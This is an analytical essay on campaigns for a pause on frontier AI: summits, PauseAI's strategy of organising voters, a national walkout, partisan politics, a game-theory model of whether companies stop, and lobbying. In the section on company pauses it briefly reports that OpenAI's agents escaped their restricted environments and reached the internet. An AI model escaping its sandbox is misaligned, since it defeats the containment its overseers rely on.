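Summits offer campaigners attention. Jasper observes in his introduction to Jasper and Duyvendak that some political arenas contain only the people taking part, while others have a huge audience and very few participants. Summits are closer to the second kind. Reporters from many countries need stories for a few days but have very little access to the negotiating rooms, so even a modest protest can get coverage. Campaigners may also have allies inside, since an expert who advises a delegation can support a campaign too, and can get a sentence into a draft more easily than an outsider can.

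A summit also gives politicians a deadline for having something to announce. The companies' rush to publish safety rules before Paris shows that a deadline can work even without penalties. But deadlines work best for promises that are cheap to keep, and a ban on frontier training would be extremely expensive.

The best argument for summits is that a small country can start a treaty there without waiting for a large one. Campaigners had demanded a ban on anti-personnel landmines for years when, in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one. He had not secured the great powers' agreement. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but 122 countries signed on time.

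A landmine ban protects people in the countries that obey it, even if others refuse. If those 122 countries had banned frontier AI training and the United States and China had not, nearly all of the training would have continued. A treaty among smaller states could still deny the companies access to markets, data centres or essential machinery, especially if it included the Netherlands, where ASML is based. That would put pressure on the two main powers, but they would still have to agree before the race ended. Members can also leave a treaty, as Finland, whose president now leads the call for control of frontier AI, left the landmine treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia.

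The next meeting in the series that began at Bletchley is the Geneva AI Summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who used to run the physics laboratory CERN, will organise it, and the Swiss government has set aside almost 6 million francs (ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). Campaigners in Europe have about six months to get a treaty onto their governments' agendas before the summit. The United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028, which may be too late if a company achieves recursive self-improvement by 2027, as Jacob Coxon fears one could.

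## The case for organising the public first

A government that signs an AI treaty has to defend it at home, where AI companies will lobby against it and few voters are likely to reward politicians for supporting it. PauseAI thinks this explains why politicians who accept that AI could kill everyone rarely do anything about it. Da Rui and Fournes argue that campaigners already have convincing briefings and detailed proposals but lack a constituency, meaning voters organised and visible enough that politicians expect to gain or lose support depending on how they handle the issue.

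Their essay opens with an imaginary Member of the European Parliament (MEP) who is briefed by someone from ControlAI, mostly believes what she hears, and does nothing. To act, she would have to oppose an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and her constituents write to her about other things. If she had spent six months hearing from voters who would remember the issue at the next election, she would have enough political support to act on the same briefing.

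The example behind this argument is Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green MEP who spoke to PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February 2026. In one passage, da Rui and Fournes write that she agreed with them but asked for more public support. Their summary makes the stronger claim that an MEP "could not act without public support". A politician who asks for more support may need it to act, but she may also be encouraging volunteers or politely ending a conversation.

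A PauseAI volunteer in Australia described a similar experience in a comment under the essay. At the volunteer's first meeting, a politician's staffer said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this implausible, given how worried people said they were in surveys, but later accepted that most people who worry about AI never contact a politician about it.

Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, adds a reason why politicians keep quiet about extinction. Clients stay with a fund manager who loses money when everyone does, because the manager can blame the market, but they leave one who loses money alone. Politicians who speak up early take a similar risk of being wrong alone, which is much smaller if many respectable people are already saying the same thing.

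Politicians sometimes act without much public pressure. ControlAI collected over 100 signatures from British politicians, though voters had sent hardly any letters. A commenter also pointed to the American government's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, which no visible public campaign had asked for. PauseAI replied that it had never meant that policymakers do nothing without a constituency. Its more modest and more believable claim is that a lasting international pause would go against the interests of a powerful industry and of governments that want to stay ahead, and that an executive can cancel a measure as quickly as it imposed it.

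### Five conditions for a pause

Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions they think must be met before governments will agree to a pause. They believe a movement can help with three of them.

| Condition | Who would mainly supply it |
|---|---|
| A public mandate so visible that leaders gain by signing | The movement |
| Agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course | Experts and policy organisations |
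| Enough political will in several major powers to make refusing unattractive | The movement |
| A technical and legal framework that is ready to use | Experts and policy organisations |
| The ability to turn a sudden crisis into political action | The movement |

PauseAI is weakest at building political will in the major powers. Its federation has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation. An Australian volunteer argued in the comments that his country is on good terms with Washington and trades heavily with Beijing, so it has some influence on both. Another commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it began with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. The voters PauseAI organises in Canberra or Paris can reach the governments that matter most only through their own governments.

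For the last condition, da Rui and Fournes borrow the "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. A single event brings in far more people than a movement normally has, and politicians briefly consider things they had ruled out. Only a movement that already exists can make use of it. September 2026 looked like such a moment, when Jacob Coxon's resignation brought PauseAI a rush of volunteers. The group had predicted the moment but could not afford to prepare for it. Months earlier, it had warned that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in.

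### Tilly's four signals and Moyer's four roles

The essay relies on two frameworks from the study of movements. The first comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that political leaders take a movement seriously when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A movement shows worthiness when its members seem respectable and deserving of a hearing, unity when they all ask for the same thing, and numbers when many people march or sign a petition. Members show commitment by giving up something for the cause, even if it is only a day of their weekend.

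A hunger striker outside Anthropic shows great commitment but not numbers. Da Rui and Fournes want to show all four of the qualities Tilly identified in social movements: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They draw on his work to answer the worry that a flood of clumsy letters will persuade nobody. The letters only have to show a politician that many voters care enough to look up her address and work out what to say, because experts do the persuading in their briefings. Experienced volunteers who meet her in person can show worthiness.

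However, PauseAI also has a tool, Activoice, that lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute. This increases the number of emails but removes most of the effort that was supposed to prove commitment. A politician's staff can presumably tell when a few hundred similar emails came from the same website.

The second framework comes from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought that a lasting movement needs people in four roles and tends to stall when one role is empty or crowds out the others. Citizens make the concern seem normal and legitimate. Da Rui and Fournes count educators, researchers who resign from AI companies, and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton among them. Reformers work inside institutions, as ControlAI and MIRI do. Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. Change agents organise ordinary people into a majority, the role PauseAI claims for itself.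 It holds marches to show how many supporters it has, and tries to make them look as mainstream as possible.

Da Rui and Fournes call Moyer's scheme a practitioner's heuristic and don't claim it is proven. The roles can get in each other's way. One commenter who works with AI safety groups complained that the head of PauseAI US publicly attacks people like him for dealing with AI companies, making it hard for them to work with her organisation. Another thought it useful for someone to ask AI safety people whether they were complicit.

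### What PauseAI says it has done

All the figures here come from da Rui and Fournes, who were asking for donations. They report thousands of supporters and volunteers, and say around 200 people a month were applying to volunteer even before the autumn. The French chapter has more than 100 paying members and paid staff, and the German one has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag. Eight MEPs came to the Brussels conference. The first federation-wide campaign, before the New Delhi summit, involved 12 chapters and produced thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries.

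About 300 people joined PauseAI's march in London in February 2026, which the group called the largest AI safety protest so far. Only a handful had come to its first protest in May 2023. The marchers went from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta, together with groups that campaign against the harms AI causes today. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who came because of those harms ended the day agreeing on a pause "of their own accord". Someone who was there disputes this in the comments, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, that nobody changed their mind, and that the organisers had chosen the demand for a pause before the march began.

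PauseAI said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. With $3.5 million it would hire five regional organisers and run its first paid advertising. Fournes is more than 80% confident that the group could build a large, effective movement in under two years with ten times its resources, but he offers no calculation to support this. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, asked why the Future of Life Institute had attracted so much more support for a similar demand, and wondered whether PauseAI had a poor reputation. PauseAI answered that the institute had spent $17 million in 2024 alone. This is a fair point, but it also shows how much more money the task might take.

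PauseAI hopes to recruit mainly through friends. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who dropped out to know other participants and to have organised before. Strength of conviction made less difference. PauseAI therefore trains volunteers to train others. This is slower than advertising at first but could bring in people who stay.

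### A freeze on AI, and everything else

In mid-2025, Waging Nonviolence (2025) observed that AI protests were still scattered and local, each directed at a particular harm, whereas the climate movement had joined many such concerns into one global call. Irreplaceable is trying to do the same for AI. It starts with what already angers Americans, such as electricity bills, layoffs and data centres, and adds the danger of extinction. "We will not give up our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives," it said when it called a National Walkout to Freeze AI for 20 October 2026.

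The walkout had 18 partner organisations. Three of them, Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control and Evitable, work mainly on AI risk. Most of the rest are groups with other causes, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and the union National Nurses United. The partners asked for an immediate freeze on AI development until the public had a say in it.

Protos had reported that Irreplaceable was planning walkouts at more than 100 colleges and paying organisers $2,000 a week, each responsible for about a dozen campuses. KQED reported rallies in 50 cities and campuses on the day. About two dozen people attended the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every rally had been that size, the national total would have been about 1,200. Some were probably larger, but the local reports from Boston, Colorado and Florida give no crowd sizes.

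Stop the AI Race had drawn perhaps 400 people in the same city in July, with a much narrower demand. The comparison is a little unfair because the July march was on a Saturday, while people had to leave work or class for the October one. Still, adding jobs, water and electricity bills to the cause did not draw a bigger crowd in San Francisco, where AI companies are well known.

People's demands also varied from place to place. At Florida A&M University, students organising with Dream Defenders talked mainly about surveillance and about software that rejects job applications (WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*). The organiser at the Colorado School of Mines was concerned about cheating, jobs and the climate. Denver7 reported that the Denver crowd stood outside the Public Utilities Commission and that its organiser asked for a statewide moratorium and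 rules on data centres. The president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association told the Boston rally that his members wanted "educators, not ed-tech" (Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026)).

At least one news report also obscured the main demand, a freeze on AI development. Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* mentioned that demand, but its headline and opening line gave readers the impression that the students were protesting data center construction. A politician who saw only the headline could support a pause on local construction and believe she had met the protesters' demand.

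### Whether there is time

The most serious objection to organising the public first is that it takes too long. Irreplaceable plans to build its base in 2026, agree on a federal agenda with its allies in 2027, make AI an election issue in 2028 and push a new president and Congress to legislate in 2029. PauseAI talks of reaching critical mass in two to three years. Coxon thinks a company could achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027.

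PauseAI's British chapter says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, the 300 marchers of February 2026 would become about 31,000 by January 2030, and wouldn't reach a million until late 2032. A million people attended the 1982 protest for a nuclear freeze that Irreplaceable takes as its model. Protests rarely grow this smoothly, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows that steady growth won't be enough on short timelines.

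Organisers reply that they are counting on sudden growth, as in the Englers' whirlwind, and that someone has to do the slow work first. The events of September support the expectation of sudden growth, but give less support to the idea that voters have to be organised before lawmakers will listen. Nate Soares of MIRI said he used to fight for lawmakers' attention, but that in September about six representatives came through a meeting planned with one, asking what to do. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz attributes the change to the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares's book had persuaded Greg Casar, who went on to co-sponsor the Sanders bill.

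None of these lawmakers was responding to an organised constituency. They may nonetheless have been responding to voters, because public attention to AI jumped in the same weeks, though a pollster Mowshowitz quotes still ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues. Asking for a meeting is also easy, whereas PauseAI's theory is about whether the same representatives will vote for a ban after the industry has lobbied them.

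### Whether the movement would stay on the subject

People who join because they dislike AI may not care much about extinction. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of its new members are much more interested in other risks or grievances. The attendee who disputed the account of the London march also said that PauseAI's speaker there never mentioned extinction. General anger at AI can also lead people to support violence. After the attack on Sam Altman's house in April, Transformer found social media users outside the AI world cheering the man who threw the bomb.

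Da Rui and Fournes have tried to prevent this through PauseAI's structure. Each chapter adopts the same mission, public positions and code of conduct. Chapters can add to these but not contradict them, and the central organisation can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. PauseAI won't ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence. It also keeps to a single demand, since a crowd can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. A simple demand brought Sloan to the July march in San Francisco.

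Critics also worry about what happens if the movement succeeds. One commenter relayed the argument that AI companies would turn a large but vague public demand for regulation into rules that protect them from competitors. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to control the railways but which, its critics say, came to serve them. PauseAI says a precise demand is harder to twist, because supporters would notice if the companies offered something else. Another commenter pointed out that any attempt at regulation carries this danger, including one that experts negotiate in private.

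PauseAI is closer to Irreplaceable than this suggests. Its second international campaign has the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job" and uses people's fear of unemployment to start a conversation about extinction. In France the campaign brought in six partner organisations and held demonstrations in three cities. Both groups begin with jobs, but PauseAI leads people from there to one demand, while Irreplaceable keeps jobs as a demand in its own right.

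### Left and right

A mass movement can also become associated with one party. Most of the walkout's partners are on the American left, and a Republican who might have supported a pause could easily decide that it is a left-wing cause. In September, a senior editor at The American Conservative warned of a "developing right-wing consensus" that fear of AI is foolish or worse (*The Left Is Right About AI*). The editor disagreed with that consensus, but began by apologising for agreeing with a liberal columnist.

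Organisers have tried to reach conservatives separately. Humans First calls itself a conservative movement, and its public face is the right-wing activist Amy Kremer. It held protests against data centres in July 2026. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) attacked it as a front for the left, because a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had organised one of the protests. Townhall also relayed reports by Fox News and NBC that the group's first employees were staff of the Center for AI Safety, that the centre lent it start-up money, and that several of the protests were poorly attended.

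Protos makes a similar claim about Irreplaceable, citing an announcement that described the group as originating from the Center for AI Safety. Both articles are hostile. If both are right, one AI safety organisation helped to start a conservative group and a largely progressive one. Helping groups on both sides is a sensible way to keep an issue from becoming one party's cause, but it lets opponents on either side call the local group a fake.

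The political left and right can work together on AI, at least to the extent of signing a joint declaration. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced one signed by the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious organisations. The institute was also spending $8 million on advertising to voters in five states, including Iowa, Kentucky and Michigan, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

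The left has also had doubts about superintelligence. In February Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* described a consensus among left-wing magazines that language models only predict the next word, and that talk of superintelligence is therefore marketing. People who think this may march against AI companies, but they won't insist on banning something they consider impossible. The summer's break-ins changed more minds on the left than years of argument had, and by September The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* was telling left-wing readers to be afraid and "regulate aggressively".

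A party split would hurt some plans more than others. Irreplaceable doesn't expect a federal law before 2029, when there will be a new president, and could in principle win with one party. Anyone who wants a law sooner needs President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and so needs Republican support.

### What the allies would settle for

Even allies who march together may want different laws. A limit on the largest training runs does nothing for an illustrator whose work has already been used to train an image generator, or for a nurse whose hospital has bought software to replace her judgement. A ban on new data centres in Colorado would please the Denver marchers, but a company could train its next model in Texas. The declaration that Bannon and the teachers signed contains 34 principles, including labels on AI-generated content and a ban on legal personhood for AI systems.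 A government could adopt either of these without slowing AI development.

Politicians can divide a broad coalition by meeting only some of its demands. In Northern Ireland in 1968, partial reforms satisfied the moderates and left the student radicals marching alone. Congress could divide an AI coalition by passing a law on deepfakes and electricity prices, which would cost the frontier companies little. The unions and climate groups might reasonably accept it, and the people who fear extinction would lose most of their allies.

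Supporters of broad coalitions answer that people who fear extinction don't have those numbers now. They also say a freeze would help nearly everyone involved, because workers and schools would gain time to adapt even if existing systems stayed in use. PauseAI makes a related argument for its narrower approach. It says voters who understand the danger would be useful for any serious safety law, even if governments never agree to a pause. Irreplaceable does not plan to settle its federal agenda until 2027, so its partners haven't yet had to decide which demands they would give up.

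## Whether one company will stop while its rivals continue

Campaigners who press AI companies need to know what a chief executive would do if her rivals stopped. She might stop too, or try to pull ahead.

### A game with two companies

Suppose only two companies train frontier models, and each must either stop or race for the next year. The numbers here are invented. If both make the same choice, they split the market and earn 5 points of profit each. If only one races, it earns 9 and the other earns 1. Racing also risks a disaster that would hurt both. The chance of disaster is zero if both stop, 15% if one races and 20% if both race, so a single racer creates most of the risk.

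A company's total is its profit minus the chance of disaster multiplied by the number of points its leaders think they would lose in a disaster. If they think they would lose 20 points, a company that races alone gets 9 − 0.15 × 20, or 6.

| | A's profit | Chance of disaster | A's total if a disaster costs 20 | A's total if a disaster costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 5 | 0% | 5 | 5 |
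| A races, B stops | 9 | 15% | 6 | 3 |
| A stops, B races | 1 | 15% | −2 | −5 |
| Both race | 5 | 20% | 1 | −3 |

When the loss from a disaster is 20, company A does better by racing whatever company B does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B stops, and 1 instead of −2 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and A still does better by racing even if B promises to stop.

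When a disaster costs 40, A still races if B does, but prefers to stop if B stops, because stopping then gives it 5 and racing gives it 3. This is called the assurance game. Let p be the probability A assigns to B stopping. A expects 5p − 5(1 − p) from stopping and 3p − 3(1 − p) from racing, so it should stop if p is above one half. A promise that raised p from 30% to 60% would change A's decision from racing to stopping.

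If the leaders counted the disaster as a loss of 100, A would stop even if B raced, because stopping would score −14 and racing −15. StopAI thinks executives should reason like this. But the result depends on A's absence reducing the danger from 20% to 15%. An executive who thinks her rivals would cause the same disaster anyway has no reason to stop alone, however much she fears it.

A conditional pause assumes that the companies are in an assurance game, in which each would stop if it were confident the others would too. "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop," Trazzi told the marchers in July, according to Financial Express.

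Verification makes a promise easier to believe, and it can sustain a pause even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A will start racing again as soon as it catches B cheating. If that takes three months, then over a year B gets a quarter of the 6 points for racing alone and three quarters of the 1 point for racing together. That totals 2.25, compared with 5 for keeping its promise. B gains by cheating only if A takes more than about nine and a half months to notice. If a short head start gave B a permanent lead, as recursive self-improvement might, inspectors would have to detect cheating much faster.

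If A and B stop but a third developer, which has promised nothing, keeps racing, A and B are each in the position of a company that stopped alone. They may have some time before this hurts them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A pause among American companies could therefore last some months, but Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. This is why the campaigners' demand covers every major developer in the world.

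### What executives say they would do

Hassabis's answer at Davos in January 2026 suggests that he sees an assurance game. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He said "I think so." Executives don't have that assurance in practice, and his answer doesn't show whether he would risk a pause without it, only that he would prefer one if his rivals agreed.

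Stop The AI Race credited public pressure, but Hassabis went on to say he had always dreamed of developers collaborating as artificial general intelligence approached, so the hunger strike outside his office probably didn't change his mind.

He made more detailed proposals in July, calling for an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, and for companies to coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Neither these proposals nor his answer at Davos commits DeepMind to slowing down first.

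Amodei's view is harder to determine. Anthropic's rules used to commit it to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That condition suggests that competition was the main reason for the change. But a company races when its rival does in both games, so the change doesn't show which one Anthropic thinks it is playing. Reichstadter had ended his hunger strike outside the company's office about five months earlier, and the protest evidently hadn't embarrassed Anthropic enough to make it keep its commitment.

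In June, Anthropic said it expected to pause if others verifiably did. It wanted a system that would prevent a bad actor from using a coordinated slowdown "to jump ahead in secret", as Slashdot quotes it. It also wanted companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Both problems, cheating and outside developers, also appear in the game.

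Anthropic gave its own progress as the reason for its statement. Its researchers reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code and that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points to another possible motive, because Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares a few days before the statement. Protesters had asked Amodei for almost the same statement in March, but nothing on record connects their protest to it.

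On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do. If careful work cut the chance of disaster to 2% with one company racing and 3% with both, a company that counted disaster as a loss of 40 points would get 8.2 from racing while its rival stopped. It would be back in the prisoner's dilemma and would not stop, whatever its rival promised.

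thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters, and suspects that he would not. Campaigners should want an answer too, since it would tell them whether their demand could ever work on him. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, and that the industry needs to slow down.

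### Agreement without a date

The employees' July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is addressed to Washington and does not ask the signatories' employers to stop anything. Its main concern is that no company or country can be sure the others would slow down too. It says that each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together.

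The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Such knowledge could raise each company's estimate of p, although agreeing that a pause might be necessary is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to start one.

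On 12 September Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing AI development. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei had proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and the industry manage the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. The agreement followed the resignation of Coxon, an Anthropic researcher (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). His resignation and the summer's break-ins are therefore more likely causes than the marches, though the marches may have helped his warning find an audience.

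None of the executives set a date for stopping. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit evaluators, which is a useful start on verification, but thezvi writes that the companies have not given them the full access promised. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, while Amodei asked for a law that would bind everyone. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) also quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, who accuses Amodei of seeking rules that only large companies can afford. If Sacks is right, an executive might ask for regulation without being willing to give up her company's lead.

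### What companies did while rivals kept going

OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. In the table, "pretraining" means the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge body of data. "Reinforcement learning" is a later stage that trains the model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Company's stated reason |
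|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | The Hugging Face break-in and a new model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests using its own agents | A research model had gained limited internet access |
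| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models | Better security and alignment |

The causes of the two OpenAI pauses are fairly clear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the July break-in also reached four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously capable at hacking. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Its explanation doesn't mention protesters, which doesn't show that they had no influence, since a company has little reason to credit them, but the incidents are enough to explain both pauses.

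The September pause has ended too. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet, and that the company fixed the flaws they used. OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, outside evaluators that had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses.

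Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped. In an assurance game, a company that sees its rival stop should stop too. But the release isn't a fair test of that prediction, because Anthropic may not yet have known about the pause, and OpenAI hadn't invited anyone to join it.

Anthropic's delay is different because no accident preceded it, at least by Amodei's account. He wrote that the company would delay further if necessary, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

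Some of the protests came too late to have caused the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. The sit-in at its doors and Callender's hunger strike came weeks later. The marches in July and September were early enough that they could have contributed, but so were the summer's break-ins and growing unease among staff. Axios reported in November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of that report, so pressure from employees is a plausible cause.

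Outsiders also can't check the delay, as Tech Trenches points out, because only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start. Tech Trenches still believes the schedule changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but a rival deciding whether to stop would want stronger evidence than that risk.

The game leaves out that a company bears much of the loss from an accident it causes, which can be reason enough to stop alone. Suppose a company would lose 10 points from a break-in, through lawsuits and lost customers, and a month of repairs would cut the chance of one from 30% to 5%. The repairs are worth 2.5 points, so if the company loses 1 point from the month's delay, it should stop whatever its rivals do. Campaigners can encourage such pauses by making accidents more expensive for companies, for example by demanding that they pay for the damage. But this reason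 to stay stopped disappears once the repairs are finished.

These pauses fall far short of the one campaigners want. OpenAI's two halts lasted 25 days in total, although the restrictions on its largest run lasted longer. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in such a close race. Investors did not punish Anthropic for this short delay, which left its current products on sale. Its shares rose about 7% on the day he announced it, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

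Lifland thinks somebody should go much further and stop first. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants the two governments to negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Stopping first makes sense in the assurance game, because a rival that sees you have stopped no longer has to trust your promise, but in the prisoner's dilemma the rival would take the lead.

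Amodei describes another way a company could benefit from going first. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In the game where a disaster takes away 40 points, a company loses 2 points by stopping while a rival races, so it would need to gain more than that from better recruits or loyal staff. thezvi warns that applicants may praise safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Still, researchers who actually refused jobs at companies that kept racing would give those companies a reason to stop.

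### Supermarkets and genetically modified food

European supermarkets gave up a new technology under public pressure in the late 1990s. Friends of the Earth and other groups used leaflets and media campaigns to press them to stop selling genetically modified (GM) food. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, agreed in March 1998, and other major supermarkets and food manufacturers followed by the spring of 1999. The case shows that public pressure can move companies, but it isn't evidence that the protesters were right about the danger. Most scientists consider the approved GM foods safe.

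The supermarkets had little to lose by dropping GM ingredients, which made food slightly cheaper but offered shoppers no other obvious benefit. Monsanto, which developed GM seeds, had far more to lose. Worldwide sales of GM seed had risen from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Campaigners bypassed the developers by persuading the shops that sold food to the public.

The public and several governments were also turning against GM food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Newspaper coverage of mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep, though unrelated to GM food, made people uneasy about what scientists and farmers were doing. Several governments had begun to ban GM crops in 1997, before the supermarkets gave in, and in June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new ones. The supermarkets' decisions therefore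 added to an existing political trend.

Activists also pressured the developers by destroying crops in test fields. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though new regulation and the loss of customers presumably explain part of the fall.

AI developers will probably be less responsive than the supermarkets were. They are not working mainly for short-term profit, and OpenAI kept going after losing about $540 million in 2022. AI also has so many uses that a boycott has no single product to target. And many people use chatbots for free, so they have no payments to withhold.

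The first reason is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because Anthropic now has public shareholders and large business customers. Those customers could do what the supermarkets did, for example by refusing to buy from a company that won't accept independent inspection, although AI is much more useful to a bank than GM soya was to a shopper.

Technology companies have given in to smaller demands. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June, about three months after the project became public, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, but it kept developing AI.

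Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research into more capable ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Campaigners could ask him to adopt the longer wait now, with independent evaluators to check it. Anthropic would lose some time to its rivals, and his answer would show how much he is willing to give up while they continue.

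## Whether legislatures will bind the companies

Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait before using a new frontier model for AI research, but Congress has not yet passed any safety law for frontier AI. Three American states and the European Union have. Their laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, and a company can comply while training models as fast as before. Whether lawmakers go further depends partly on who else lobbies them and pays for election advertising.

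### Five meetings a week

In Britain, AI companies meet ministers far more often than campaigners do. lgonza and a co-author, who have ties to ControlAI, counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters between October 2024 and December 2025. The technology department held 314 of them, or about five a week. Industry voices there outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1, and Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than all non-industry groups combined. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister in that time, and none at the technology department.

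ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, so it isn't quite competing with the companies for the same people. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to meet companies that might build data centres or sell software to hospitals, and the count of meetings doesn't show what anyone asked for. But a British bill usually needs ministers' support, and those ministers hear about AI almost entirely from people who make money from it.

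### What the election money bought

American companies and investors can also spend on elections. In the November 2026 midterms, two networks of super PACs took opposite sides on AI rules. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports how much they spent.

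| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **What it wants** | Light national rules | Stricter regulation |
| **Best-known backers** | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| **Spending** | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| **Candidates backed** | 48 | 17 |
| **Candidates elected** | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

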